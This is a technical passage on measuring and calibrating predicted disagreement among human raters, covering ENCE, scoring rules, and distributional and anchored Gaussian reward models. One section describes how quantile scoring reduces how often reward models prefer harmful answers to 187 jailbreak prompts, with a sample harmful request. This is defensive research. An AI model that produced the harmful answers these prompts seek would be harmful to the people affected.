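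A short calculation reproduces this result. With normal errors and one observation per prediction, the observed standard deviation in a bin of k cases has a relative standard error of about 1/sqrt(2k). The average absolute value of a normal error is sqrt(2/pi), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. For M cases in N bins, k is M/N, so the expected ENCE is about sqrt(N / (pi M)). With 36 bins and 5,000 cases, this is 4.8%.

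Collecting several ratings per answer lowers the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) of a perfectly calibrated model, but not to zero. With four roughly normal ratings for each of 1,000 answers, it would be about 3% with ten bins and 7% with fifty. Two studies that use different numbers of bins can therefore report different errors for equally well-calibrated models. The number of bins matters much less if a model is badly miscalibrated. In one of Pernot's materials-science datasets, the ENCE before recalibration was about 30%, far more than chance could explain.

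Pernot's remedy is to compute ENCE for several numbers of bins, plot it against the square root of that number, fit a straight line and extend it back to zero. If the predictions are calibrated, the confidence interval of the intercept should include 0. He applied this to predictions of the energy that holds molecules together, for 13,885 molecules from the QM9 dataset. The model's developers had reported an ENCE of about 5% with 15 bins. The intercept was lower, at 1.9%, but differed significantly from 0.

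When many cases share the same predicted uncertainty, the arbitrary order of the data determines which bin each case goes into, and ENCE depends on that order. The QM9 uncertainties had only 138 distinct values after isotonic regression, a correction that replaces uncertainties with a step function of their original values. In *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, Pernot (2023) sorted the tied cases by the size of their errors as a worst case, and the ENCE with 50 bins rose from 0.063 to 0.33. Random reordering changed ENCE very little, although about 8% of the random orders passed the intercept test that the original order had failed. A language model that states its variance predictions in round numbers would also produce ties. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping all tied cases in the same bin.

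### Calibration by prediction and by topic

All these measures group answers by predicted variance. Suppose a model predicts a variance of 1 for a hundred answers about politics and a hundred about programming, and the observed variances average 1.5 and 0.5. The bin containing all two hundred has an average observed variance of 1, so the model appears calibrated. A model can be calibrated among cases with the same predicted uncertainty but not among cases with similar inputs, or vice versa. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, calls the first property "consistency" and the second "adaptivity".

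Over the whole QM9 dataset, the mean squared z-score of the predictions was 0.96, close to the ideal of 1. Pernot then divided the molecules into 100 bins in three ways and counted the bins where the 95% confidence interval for the mean squared z-score contained 1. About 95 bins should pass if the model is calibrated. When he sorted the molecules by predicted uncertainty, 86 passed. Only 60 passed when he sorted by molecular mass, and 62 when he sorted by the share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. For many of the lighter molecules the mean squared z-score was around 0.5, so the predicted standard deviations were about 1.4 times too large.

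For a preference model, the corresponding inputs could be the prompt's topic, the answer's length or its language. Such tests need a lot of data. Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin for a reliable confidence interval, and recommends using the share of passing bins only for datasets of more than 10,000 cases. Few collections of chatbot answers with several ratings each are large enough for many narrow groups, so a researcher would have to choose a few broad ones in advance. Random groups are a poor substitute because they are unlikely to isolate the topic on which the model fails.

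### When a wrong mean looks like a wrong variance

Pernot's datasets have one correct value per case, so the observed quantity in each bin is the mean squared error of the prediction. Researchers can do the same with ratings, even if each answer has only one, but they then measure something other than the rating variance. Let m be the true mean rating of an answer, v its rating variance and p the predicted mean. The distance of a rating y from the prediction is (y - m) + (m - p). Squaring this and averaging over raters removes the cross term, because y - m averages 0:

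average of (y - p)^2 = v + (m - p)^2

Suppose an answer's ratings have a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 0.8, and the model predicts a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.8. The average squared distance of the ratings from the predicted mean is 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05, so the predicted variance looks too small even though it is exactly right. Raising it to 1.05 would improve the model's score on this test but make its forecast of disagreement worse.

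The same problem arises in training. The usual loss for a model that predicts a normal distribution with mean p and variance s^2 is

(y - p)^2 / (2 s^2) + (1/2) log(2 pi s^2)

This loss, averaged over raters, is lowest when s^2 equals v + (m - p)^2, so the predicted variance includes the squared error in the predicted mean. That makes it useful for estimating how far a new rating will fall from the prediction, but it overstates disagreement among raters, especially on unfamiliar topics, where the predicted means are likely to be worst.

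With at least two ratings per answer, a researcher can separate the variance among raters from the error in the predicted mean. The sample variance measures distances from the raters' own mean, so an error in the predicted mean does not affect it. The researcher can therefore estimate the average squared error of the predicted mean by subtracting the mean sample variance from the ratings' mean squared distance from the prediction. In the example this is 1.05 - 0.8 = 0.25, which corresponds to an error of half a point.

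### Correlation and its ceiling

Many studies report the correlation between predicted and observed variance across answers. It shows whether the model predicts higher variance for divisive answers than for uncontroversial ones, but not whether the predictions are the right size, because doubling every predicted variance or adding 1 to each leaves the correlation unchanged. In the three-bin example, the ordinary correlation between the bin means is 0.95 and the rank correlation is 1, although the ENCE is 0.23.

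*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* compares two models on about 106,000 comments that people rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. One model was trained to predict the variance of the ratings, and the other, a baseline, was trained only on whether ratings fell above the middle of the scale. The mean squared error of the predicted variances was 1.005 for the variance model and 2.203 for the baseline, but their rank correlations with the observed variances were similar, at 0.308 and 0.290. The two models also had the same score on a test of predicting whether there was any disagreement about a comment. Neither the correlation nor this test would have revealed that the baseline's mean squared error was about twice as large.

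A model that predicts variances in the right order but of the wrong size is fairly easy to correct. In the three-bin example, rescaling the predicted variances with a straight line (slope 0.39, intercept 0.46) reduces the ENCE from 0.23 to about 0.04. The developer should fit the line on one set of answers and test it on another. No such rescaling can help a model whose predictions are uncorrelated with the observed variances.

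Even a perfect model cannot reach a correlation of 1 with observed variances, because these contain sampling error. The highest possible correlation is the standard deviation of the true variances divided by that of the observed ones. Suppose again that the true variances have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and that ratings are roughly normal. The sampling error of a variance v from n raters has a variance of 2v^2/(n - 1), and v^2 averages 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. With four raters, sampling error therefore adds 0.83 to the 0.25 that comes from real differences between answers:

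highest correlation = 0.5 / sqrt(0.25 + 0.83) = 0.48

With fifty raters per answer, sampling error adds only 0.05, and the highest achievable correlation rises to 0.91. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be close to the maximum with four raters per answer but mediocre with fifty.

The ceiling also affects squared errors. With four raters, the perfect model in this example has a mean squared error of 0.83 against the observed variances, which is only 23% lower than the 1.08 of a model that predicts 1 for every answer.

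Researchers can estimate the ceiling from their own data if they have enough raters. With eight ratings per answer, they can split the raters into two groups of four and correlate the two groups' variances. In the example, this correlation would be about 0.23, and its square root, 0.48, is the ceiling for a comparison with four-rater variances. The best rank correlations in the study of offensive language were 0.39 on a dataset with about four raters per text, 0.45 on one with about eleven, and 0.31 on one with mostly five. The correlation is highest on the dataset with the most raters, as expected if more raters raise the ceiling, but the datasets also differ in their texts and rating scales. Without an estimate of each dataset's ceiling, we cannot tell from these correlations on which one the models did best.

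### Sharpness and scoring rules

Forecasters look at sharpness as well as calibration, because a constant prediction can be calibrated and still useless. Sharpness usually means that the predicted distributions are narrow, but the correct distribution for a divisive answer is wide. When predicting disagreement, the useful equivalent is therefore how much the predicted variances differ from answer to answer.

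If a model is calibrated, the variation in its predictions shows how much of the variation in disagreement between answers it explains. The variance of the true rating variances is then the variance of the predictions plus the average variance that remains among answers with the same prediction. In the example above, the true variances have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a calibrated model whose predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 explains 0.09/0.25, or 36%, of the variation in disagreement. If a model is uncalibrated, more variation in its predictions is not necessarily better. The predictions in the three-bin table are miscalibrated because they vary more than the observed variances do.

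Proper scoring rules reward calibration and sharpness together. A scoring rule compares a predicted distribution with a single observed rating, and it is proper if no other prediction has a better expected score than the true distribution. The training loss above is one example, and the continuous ranked probability score is another. For ratings from 1 to 5, the continuous ranked probability score is the sum of four squared differences, one for each level from 1 to 4. Each difference is the predicted probability of a rating at or below that level, minus 1 if the actual rating is at or below it and minus 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better.

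If half the raters give an answer a 1 and half give it a 5, the correct prediction scores 1, equal probabilities for all five ratings score 1.2, and a prediction that everyone will give a 3 scores 2. Lower is better, so the correct prediction gets the best score, and the method works with a single rating per answer. The correct prediction scores above 0 here because nobody can know whether the next rater will give a 1 or a 5. It scores 0 for an answer that everyone rates 3. A lower average score on one dataset than on another may therefore only mean that people disagreed less.

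Wibbeke and colleagues compared thirteen measures on 26 datasets and found that they often contradicted one another. In nearly every case, recalibrating a model improved at least one measure and worsened another. They warn that researchers could therefore wait until they have results and then pick a measure that makes their model look good. Some of this disagreement is expected, because some of their tests rank datasets by score, and scoring rules also reflect how noisy each dataset is.

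Wibbeke and colleagues' tests with artificial errors are more informative because the correct uncertainty is known. They multiplied every correct standard deviation by 0.9 and counted a measure as detecting the error if its value worsened by at least 3%. Proper scoring rules generally failed to detect the error because they change very little near their optimum, whereas ENCE and related measures almost always detected it. For example, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the model predicts 0.9, the expected training loss rises from 1.419 to 1.431, which is less than 1%, while ENCE rises from 0 to about 11%. They conclude that ENCE and a measure of prediction intervals were the most dependable. However, ENCE ignores sharpness, so it can't replace a scoring rule for choosing between models.

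### Whole distributions instead of majority labels

When people choose between labels instead of giving ratings, the model's predictions are compared with the share of people who chose each label. Calibration against the majority's label penalizes a model that predicts these shares correctly, so Baan and colleagues instead require the predicted probability of each label to equal the share of people who chose it for each item.

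They propose several measures of how far a model is from this standard. The entropy error is the entropy of the predicted distribution minus that of the human one. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same label and largest if the labels are equally popular, so a negative error means that the model understates disagreement. The entropy error does not depend on which label is more popular, so it is 0 if people split 60 to 40 and the model predicts 40 to 60. The distribution error does detect this mismatch. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares, or 0.2 in this case.

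Temperature scaling is a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. On the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, it reduced RoBERTa's average absolute entropy error from 0.30 to 0.21. The distribution error fell less, and the model still ranked all the labels in the same order as people did on 62% of items. After the correction, fewer items had very large distribution errors, but the model was also almost exactly right on fewer items.

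To find out how low the errors could realistically get, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and treated the share of votes for each label as an excellent classifier's predictions. They did this twice and compared the two histograms of distribution errors. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, was 0.004 between these histograms. The divergence between one of them and RoBERTa's histogram was 0.688, or 0.611 after the correction. The benchmark's errors are slightly too low because the 20 votes are among the 100 used for testing, but this could hardly explain so large a difference.

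The distribution error also requires many votes per item. Baan and colleagues describe it as a proper scoring rule, which is true when the human shares are known. With a single vote per item, exaggerated predictions score better than accurate ones. If people split 60 to 40, predicting 60% gives an expected error of 0.48, while predicting 100% gives 0.40.

Neither measure takes account of the order of ratings. An even split between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as an even split between 3 and 4, but the variances are 4 and 0.25. Variance has a different gap, because it does not show whether raters form opposing camps. Half the raters giving a 2 and half a 4 produces a variance of 1, and so does three quarters giving a 3 while an eighth give a 1 and an eighth a 5. The study of offensive language proposes an "opposition index" for this purpose:

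index = 2 * min(share of low ratings, share of high ratings) * (1 - share of middle ratings)

If ratings of 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, the index is 1 for the even split between 2 and 4 and about 0.06 for the other distribution. The models in that study often underestimated the index for the most polarized texts, which were also the hardest to predict.

### Vote shares and pairwise calibration

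For comparisons between two answers, the observed quantity is the vote share. The Brier score measures the squared distance between a predicted share q and a single vote y, which is 1 if the person prefers answer A and 0 otherwise. If the true share is p, its average is

average of (q - y)^2 = (q - p)^2 + p(1 - p)

The last term is the same for every model, so with enough pairs a researcher can rank models by how well they predict vote shares even if each pair has only one vote.

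In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used this property to train LLM judges. They gave the judge a reward of 1 - (q - y)^2 for each predicted share, and proved that a judge maximizes its expected reward by reporting the true shares. Using 50,000 labels for each, they trained one version of Gemma-2-9B on 50,000 pairs with one vote each, and another on 5,000 pairs with the shares from ten votes. The mean squared error against held-out vote shares was 0.076 for the version trained on single votes and 0.097 for the one trained on shares. The votes came from a Gemini model playing different personas, so the experiment shows that the training method works but not that the judge predicts human disagreement.

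Their results also show that calibration error should not be the only criterion. Temperature scaling the untrained judge gave a slightly lower expected calibration error than training on single votes (0.083 against 0.088), but the scaled judge's predictions were further from the vote shares, with a squared error of 0.084.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a group of reward models whose weights add up to 1. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If models with weights of 0.5 and 0.2 score A higher and one with a weight of 0.3 scores B higher, the predicted share for A is 70%. The error is the mean squared difference between predicted and actual shares. This standard is stricter than ordinary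 calibration, which a group could meet by predicting the average share for every pair.

Halpern and colleagues prove that a number of models proportional to 1/e is enough to keep the error to at most e, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated group of models is computationally intractable in general, so they add models one at a time. They train the first model on the vote shares and each later one on the differences between those shares and the current prediction. After adding each model, they recompute the weights of all the models.

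They trained eight models in this way, all from Llama-3-8B, on each of four datasets. Three datasets contain human votes, averaging 3.5 to 7.6 annotators per pair, and the fourth uses ten reward models in place of people. They compared the error of groups of these models with the lowest error that any single model of this kind could reach, which it would get by always choosing the majority's answer. Groups of two to four models already had a lower error than this on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

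This benchmark is easy to beat on data where annotators often disagree. If a share p of annotators form the majority, always predicting their answer has an error of (1 - p)^2. Predicting 50% for every pair has an error of (p - 0.5)^2, which is smaller whenever p is below 75%. Averaged over a dataset, the first error minus the second is 0.75 minus the average majority share. On MultiPref, where that share is 63%, a constant prediction of 50% would beat the benchmark by about 0.12. On the Reddit TL;DR summaries, where it is 84%, the constant prediction would lose by about 0.09. The result on that dataset is therefore stronger evidence that the models learned which pairs people disagree on.

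Having few annotators raises the measured error here too. Halpern and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated group has an expected error equal to the average of p(1 - p)/n, where n is the number of annotators per pair. For a 60-40 split and four annotators, this is 0.06. This expected error is the same for every group of models, so comparisons between groups remain fair, but no group can be expected to reach an error of 0.

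Pairwise calibration does not imply variance calibration. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of preferences produce the same vote shares, so the models in a calibrated group need not correspond to real groups of people. Pairwise calibration also depends only on which of the two answers each model scores higher, so multiplying one model's scores by ten would change the variance of the scores across the group without changing any predicted vote share.

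## Variance learned from pairwise choices

A Gaussian reward model can learn something about an answer's variance from how often it beats other answers, even if nobody rates the answers individually. Suppose an answer with a mean reward of 0 competes with two others, whose means are 2 and -2 and whose standard deviations are both 0.5. If people agree about the first answer, so that its standard deviation is also 0.5, it beats the worse answer 99.8% of the time and the better one 0.2% of the time. If people disagree about it and its standard deviation is 2, those figures become 83% and 17%. The model can distinguish this disagreement from a higher mean because disagreement moves both figures towards 50%, while a higher mean would raise both.

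The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this kind of model in 1927. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to chatbot reward models in 2023 and called the method distributional preference learning.

### Hidden context

The raters' income in the college-admissions example is one case of hidden context, information that affects people's judgements but is missing from the preference model's input. Siththaranjan and colleagues list four sources: facts only the rater knows (such as the date), differences between annotators, differences between the instructions annotators followed, and inconsistency within a single person. They represent all of these by one variable, z. Answer A has value u(A, z) in context z, and the share of choices that favour A over B is the share of contexts in which u(A, z) is larger than u(B, z), with ties counting half.

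Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average value if departures from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. The ranking can go wrong when some answers divide people more than others. In one example, answer A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in every pair most people prefer the answer with the higher average. Bradley-Terry training still puts B first, because 90% of people prefer B to C, while only 60% prefer A to B or A to C.

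### Two ways to predict a spread

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a distribution of values instead of a single score. In the mean-and-variance version, which is a Gaussian reward model, the network has two outputs: the mean r and a number that a smooth function converts into a positive standard deviation s. If a person chose A over B, the training loss is

-log Phi((r_A - r_B) / sqrt(s_A^2 + s_B^2))

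Suppose the predicted means for answers A and B are 1 and 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the loss is 0.08 when a person chooses A and 2.54 when they choose B. If both are 2, the losses are 0.45 and 1.02. The larger standard deviations raise the loss a little when the choice agrees with the means and lower it a lot when it doesn't, so they give a lower average loss if fewer than about 81% of people choose A. Training therefore increases the predicted standard deviations of answers when people's choices often contradict the predicted means.

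The categorical version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The predicted chance that A beats B is the probability that A's value is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the predicted chance of the actual choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues added a small bonus for spread-out distributions because it stabilized training. The bonus rewards wider distributions whether or not people disagree, so it may inflate the predicted variance.

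The first test of both versions used artificial data. Each option is a number x between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values the option at x. From 0.8 upwards, half the choices come from a context where it is worth 2x and half from one where it is worth nothing. The average value is x throughout, but the variance jumps from 0 to 0.64 at x = 0.8 and then grows as x^2, reaching 1 at x = 1.

The Borda count, the average chance of beating another option, is x + 0.1 below the jump and x/2 + 0.05 above it, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at x = 0.8. The best option, x = 1, has the same count as x = 0.45. A standard preference model learned scores that closely followed this count. The distributional models correctly assigned high variance to the options above 0.8. The researchers plotted this result but did not compare the size of the predicted variance with x^2, so the test confirms that the models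 found the divisive options, but not that they estimated the variance accurately.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

For a realistic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest reply in one part of the dataset and the more harmless reply in the other. A model trained on both parts does not receive the instruction that applied to each pair, so the instruction is hidden context.

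The original data was unsuitable because a model could guess the instruction from the prompt. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the original annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between the dataset's creators and their annotators. The spread in the combined data thus comes from two instructions and from a mixture of human and machine labels, so the experiment does not isolate disagreement among people who answered the same question.

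To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, they computed

r^2 = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average predicted variance)

where the variance of the means describes how much the predicted means differ from answer to answer. A value of 1 means that the predicted values depend only on the text of the prompt and answer.

| Training data | r^2, mean-and-variance model | r^2, categorical model |
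|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The mean-and-variance model's average predicted variance rises from 12% of the variance of the means on the helpfulness data to 89% on the combined data. Both models give higher estimates for the combined data, which contain more conflict, but the estimates differ in size. On the helpfulness data, the mean-and-variance model attributes 11% of the total variance to hidden context, and the categorical model attributes 37%. The two figures cannot both be right, and choices alone cannot show which is wrong.

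### Scoring by a low quantile

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the predicted distributions to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Such answers are often both helpful and harmful, so a model trained on both instructions should predict a wide spread for them. In one example, a user asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model predicts a higher mean for the compliant answer than for the refusal, but also a higher variance.

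The researchers therefore scored each answer by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution, the value that 1% of the distribution falls below. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A refusal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would score about -1.2, and a harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 would score about -2.5, so the refusal would score higher.

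The test used 187 jailbreak prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer, and measured how often a model scored the harmful answer higher. A second measure, helpfulness accuracy, was the share of ordinary pairs in which a model gave the higher score to the reply that annotators judged more helpful.

| Model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
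| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, combined, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, combined, by 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, combined, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, combined, by 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard model when scored by their means. Quantile scoring reduced the categorical model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, about half the standard model's rate, without changing helpfulness accuracy. The mean-and-variance model improved less and lost two points of accuracy. With 187 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the mean-and-variance model's 5-point advantage over the standard model could be due to chance, but the categorical model's 12-point advantage is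 unlikely to be.

These results are evidence that the predicted spread is larger for answers on which the two instructions conflict, and that developers can use it to avoid such answers. They are weak evidence that the predicted variances are calibrated. The refusal in the example above would still win if both true standard deviations were half or double the predicted ones, and a network that only learned to predict a wide spread for dangerous-looking requests would also do well. Neither the main experiments nor the appendix compares a predicted variance with several people's ratings of the same answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also leave open under what conditions their method estimates the distribution accurately. Other researchers later retested the mean-and-variance model on data with several annotators per answer.

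Scoring by a low quantile can also do harm. Suppose that information about the Pell Grant is worth −1 point to the 80% of students it bores and 20 points to the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2 points, compared with 0 for leaving it out, and nobody loses more than 1 point. But only 20% of students prefer it, and a Gaussian reward model can predict a share below 50% only by giving the information a lower mean than the alternative. Subtracting 2.33 standard deviations then lowers its score further, even though the spread comes from students who benefit. A developer who inspects the case by hand may notice the high variance, but it doesn't correct the ranking.

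### Why choices do not determine the size of the variance

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot determine the size of the variance in a Gaussian reward model, because multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same factor leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If A and B have means of 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the chance that A beats B is Phi(1/sqrt(2)), or 76%. If the means are 2 and 0 and both standard deviations are 2, it is Phi(2/sqrt(8)), which is also 76%. The predicted variance is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. Further comparisons could not distinguish the two, so a predicted variance learned from choices has no unit.

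Annotators normally compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt, so the factor c in the formula can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose 76% of people prefer answer A on a question about politics and 76% on a question about arithmetic. These choices fit a model that predicts a variance of 1 for the political answers and 4 for the arithmetic ones, and they fit the reverse equally well. Within a single pair, the choices also do not determine which answer's ratings vary more, because standard deviations of 1.41 and 0 give the same 76% as 1 and 1. A model can resolve these ambiguities only by treating similar prompts and answers alike, so its predicted variances depend on how the network generalizes as well as on the choices.

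This problem also partly affects the r^2 values. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by one number leaves r^2 unchanged, but adding a constant to the means of both answers to one prompt changes it. Suppose two prompts each have two answers with means 0 and 1, and every predicted variance is 0.25. The variance of the means is 0.25, so r^2 is 0.5. Adding 2 to both means for the second prompt makes the four means 0, 1, 2 and 3, which raises their variance to 1.25 and r^2 to 0.83 without changing any choice probability.

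The categorical model has fixed values from 0 to 1, but they have no unit either, because the model's loss depends only on which value is higher. Suppose it has three values, and an answer has half its probability on the lowest value and half on the middle one. The variance is 0.0625 if the values are 0, 0.5 and 1, but 0.0025 if they are 0, 0.1 and 1. The choice probabilities are the same in both cases, so the variance reflects the developer's decision to space the values evenly.

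If c is the same for all prompts, a researcher can use a small set of ratings to find the missing unit by fitting a straight line that converts predicted means into average ratings. If answers with predicted means of 0 and 1 have average ratings of 3 and 3.8, one unit of reward corresponds to 0.8 rating points. An answer with a predicted standard deviation of 1.5 should then have ratings with a standard deviation of 1.2 and a variance of 1.44. The line is fitted only to the means, so comparing 1.44 with the observed variance tests the predicted variance. If the researcher instead chose the factor that makes the average predicted and observed variances match, the comparison could test only the differences in variance between answers.

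### Tastes that go together

The Gaussian formula also assumes that a person's liking for one answer is independent of their liking for the other. In practice one person judges both, and someone who likes a blunt answer may like a second blunt answer too. If the correlation between the two likings is k, the variance of their difference is

s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2 k s_A s_B

With the means still at 1 and 0, the difference has a variance of 2 if both standard deviations are 1 and there is no correlation. It also has a variance of 2 if both standard deviations are 2 and the correlation is 0.75, because 4 + 4 - 6 = 2. Both cases predict that 76% of people prefer A, but the variance of each answer is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. Fixing the scale of the means does not remove this ambiguity.

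Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that the problem is general. They assume that people's values for a set of answers follow a joint normal distribution with arbitrary correlations. With three or more answers, infinitely many combinations of means, variances and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise choices, even when the overall level and scale are fixed. In the simplest case, all the answers have equal means, so every comparison splits 50-50 whatever the variances and correlations are.

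Asking people to pick the best of three answers supplies some of the missing information. Suppose answers A, B and C have equal means and similar spreads. If A and B appeal to the same people to almost the same degree and C appeals independently, C wins about half of the three-way choices and A and B win about a quarter each. If all three appeal independently, each wins about a third. Pairwise votes are 50-50 in both cases. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the means, variances and correlations, apart from the overall level and scale. Three-way choices therefore determine the answers' relative variances under the paper's normalization, but not the unit in which they are measured.

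Pairwise choices contain no information about rater offsets, meaning how high or low each person rates overall. Adding a constant to all of one person's values leaves their choices unchanged, and the constant can differ from person to person. A predicted variance learned from choices should therefore be compared with ratings after the researcher subtracts each person's offset. Otherwise, the predicted variance will look too small even if the model is right about disagreement.

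Another approach attaches the scale to the annotator. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, multiply the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor that depends on information about the person, such as age or expertise:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(factor * (r_A - r_B))

A large factor describes someone who nearly always picks the answer with the higher score, and a factor of 0 describes someone who chooses at random. The same ambiguity appears here, since a factor of 2 with a gap of 0.5 and a factor of 1 with a gap of 1 both give a 73% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer. Liu and colleagues remove it by assuming that the factor is the sum of a part the researcher specifies in advance and a part the model learns. The specified part fixes the unit as long as the learned part can't reproduce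 it.

This model cannot represent one answer as more divisive than another, because each person's factor is the same for all answers. Its confidence intervals measure how uncertain the reward estimate is, not how much people's ratings vary.

### Two thresholds as a ruler

Fang and colleagues solve the problem of units with a second kind of label. For each answer, it records whether the answer's value exceeds a low threshold t1 and whether it exceeds a higher threshold t2. They call these labels anchors. In a Gaussian reward model, the chance q1 of exceeding t1 is Phi((r - t1)/s), and q2 is given by the same formula with t2. Let z1 and z2 be the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to q1 and q2, so that Phi(z1) = q1 and Phi(z2) = q2. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

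s = (t2 - t1) / (z1 - z2)

r = t1 + s * z1

Suppose people rate answers from 1 to 5, and the labels record whether each rating is at least 3 and whether it is at least 4. Treating each whole-number rating as a rounded normal value puts the thresholds at 2.5 and 3.5. If 84% of people rate an answer at least 3 and 50% rate it at least 4, then z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so the standard deviation is 1 / (1 - 0) = 1 and the mean is 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. If 98% rate another answer at least 3 and 50% rate it at least 4, z1 is about 2, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the mean is again 3.5. The predicted variances are 1 and 0.25 squared rating points.

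The estimate is sensitive to errors in the shares. If the sample share for the first answer is 80% instead of 84%, the estimated variance is 1.41 instead of 1. An error of 4 percentage points is one standard error with about 84 raters, so a model with only a few labels per answer can't estimate each answer's variance separately and has to pool information from similar answers. Fang and colleagues also note that the thresholds work badly if they are too close together, because the two labels carry nearly the same information, or too extreme, because almost all answers get the same labels.

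The model learns from comparisons and anchors together:

total loss = comparison loss + lambda * anchor loss

The comparison loss measures how well the Gaussian formula predicts the vote share for each pair. The anchor loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the observed class, which is either below both thresholds, between them, or above both. For the first answer in the example, the model assigns these classes probabilities of 16%, 34% and 50%. The weight lambda was 0.1 in the experiments with language models. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimated means and standard deviations approach the true ones as both datasets grow, and that the size of the smaller dataset limits how fast this happens.

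A simulation supports the proof. The researchers generated artificial answers with known means and standard deviations and drew several votes for each pair. They labeled each anchored answer by drawing a value from its true distribution and checking which thresholds it exceeded. Over 20 runs, the anchored model recovered both the means and the standard deviations better than a Gaussian model trained only on votes. It remained clearly better even when the researchers changed 40% of the anchor labels at random.

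### Results on preference data

The experiments with language models used four datasets. MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 contain human votes, while PersonalLLM uses ten reward models instead of annotators. Fang and colleagues discarded pairs with evenly split votes, which removed some of the most divisive pairs along with the pairs people were indifferent about.

They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer counts as correct. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the Brier score for models built on Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest language model they used. Lower Brier scores are better, and predicting 50% for every pair scores 0.25. The anchors come from Skywork, a publicly available reward model, or from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model used as a judge.

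| Training data | Bradley-Terry | Gaussian, no anchors | Gaussian, Skywork anchors | Gaussian, DeepSeek-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% (0.264) | 48.1% (0.264) | 67.0% (0.216) | 58.6% (0.241) |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% (0.204) | 68.7% (0.219) | 74.9% (0.200) | 72.7% (0.198) |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% (0.222) | 65.7% (0.237) | 71.6% (0.205) | 71.5% (0.202) |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% (0.239) | 70.6% (0.236) | 71.7% (0.210) | 70.3% (0.223) |

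Without anchors, the Gaussian model was no better overall than Bradley-Terry, so adding a variance did not by itself improve the predictions. Anchors improved its Brier score on all four datasets and its accuracy in all but one case. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Skywork anchors also raised accuracy from 73.2% to 82.1% on MultiPref and from 78.7% to 82.7% on HelpSteer3. The improvement was less consistent with the 8-billion-parameter model. On HelpSteer2, the Gaussian model without anchors had a Brier score of 0.119, better than the versions with Skywork anchors (0.129) and DeepSeek-Flash anchors (0.132).

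On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the differences were smaller. With the 1-billion-parameter model, Skywork anchors raised the Gaussian model's accuracy by at most about two points, and the anchored models' Brier scores were between 0.24 and 0.26, close to the 0.25 from always predicting a probability of 0.5.

Better choice probabilities may not come from better variances. Skywork reaches 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any of the models in the table, so its labels contain much information about which answers are good. A preference model could use that information without predicting variance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a weaker judge, at 81.7%, and with HelpSteer3 the 3-billion-parameter model anchored to it reached 83.8%, so the anchored models do more than copy their teacher. But the experiments don't include a model with one fixed variance for all answers, trained on the same votes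 and anchors, which would show whether the learned variances improve the choice probabilities.

### What the anchored variance measures

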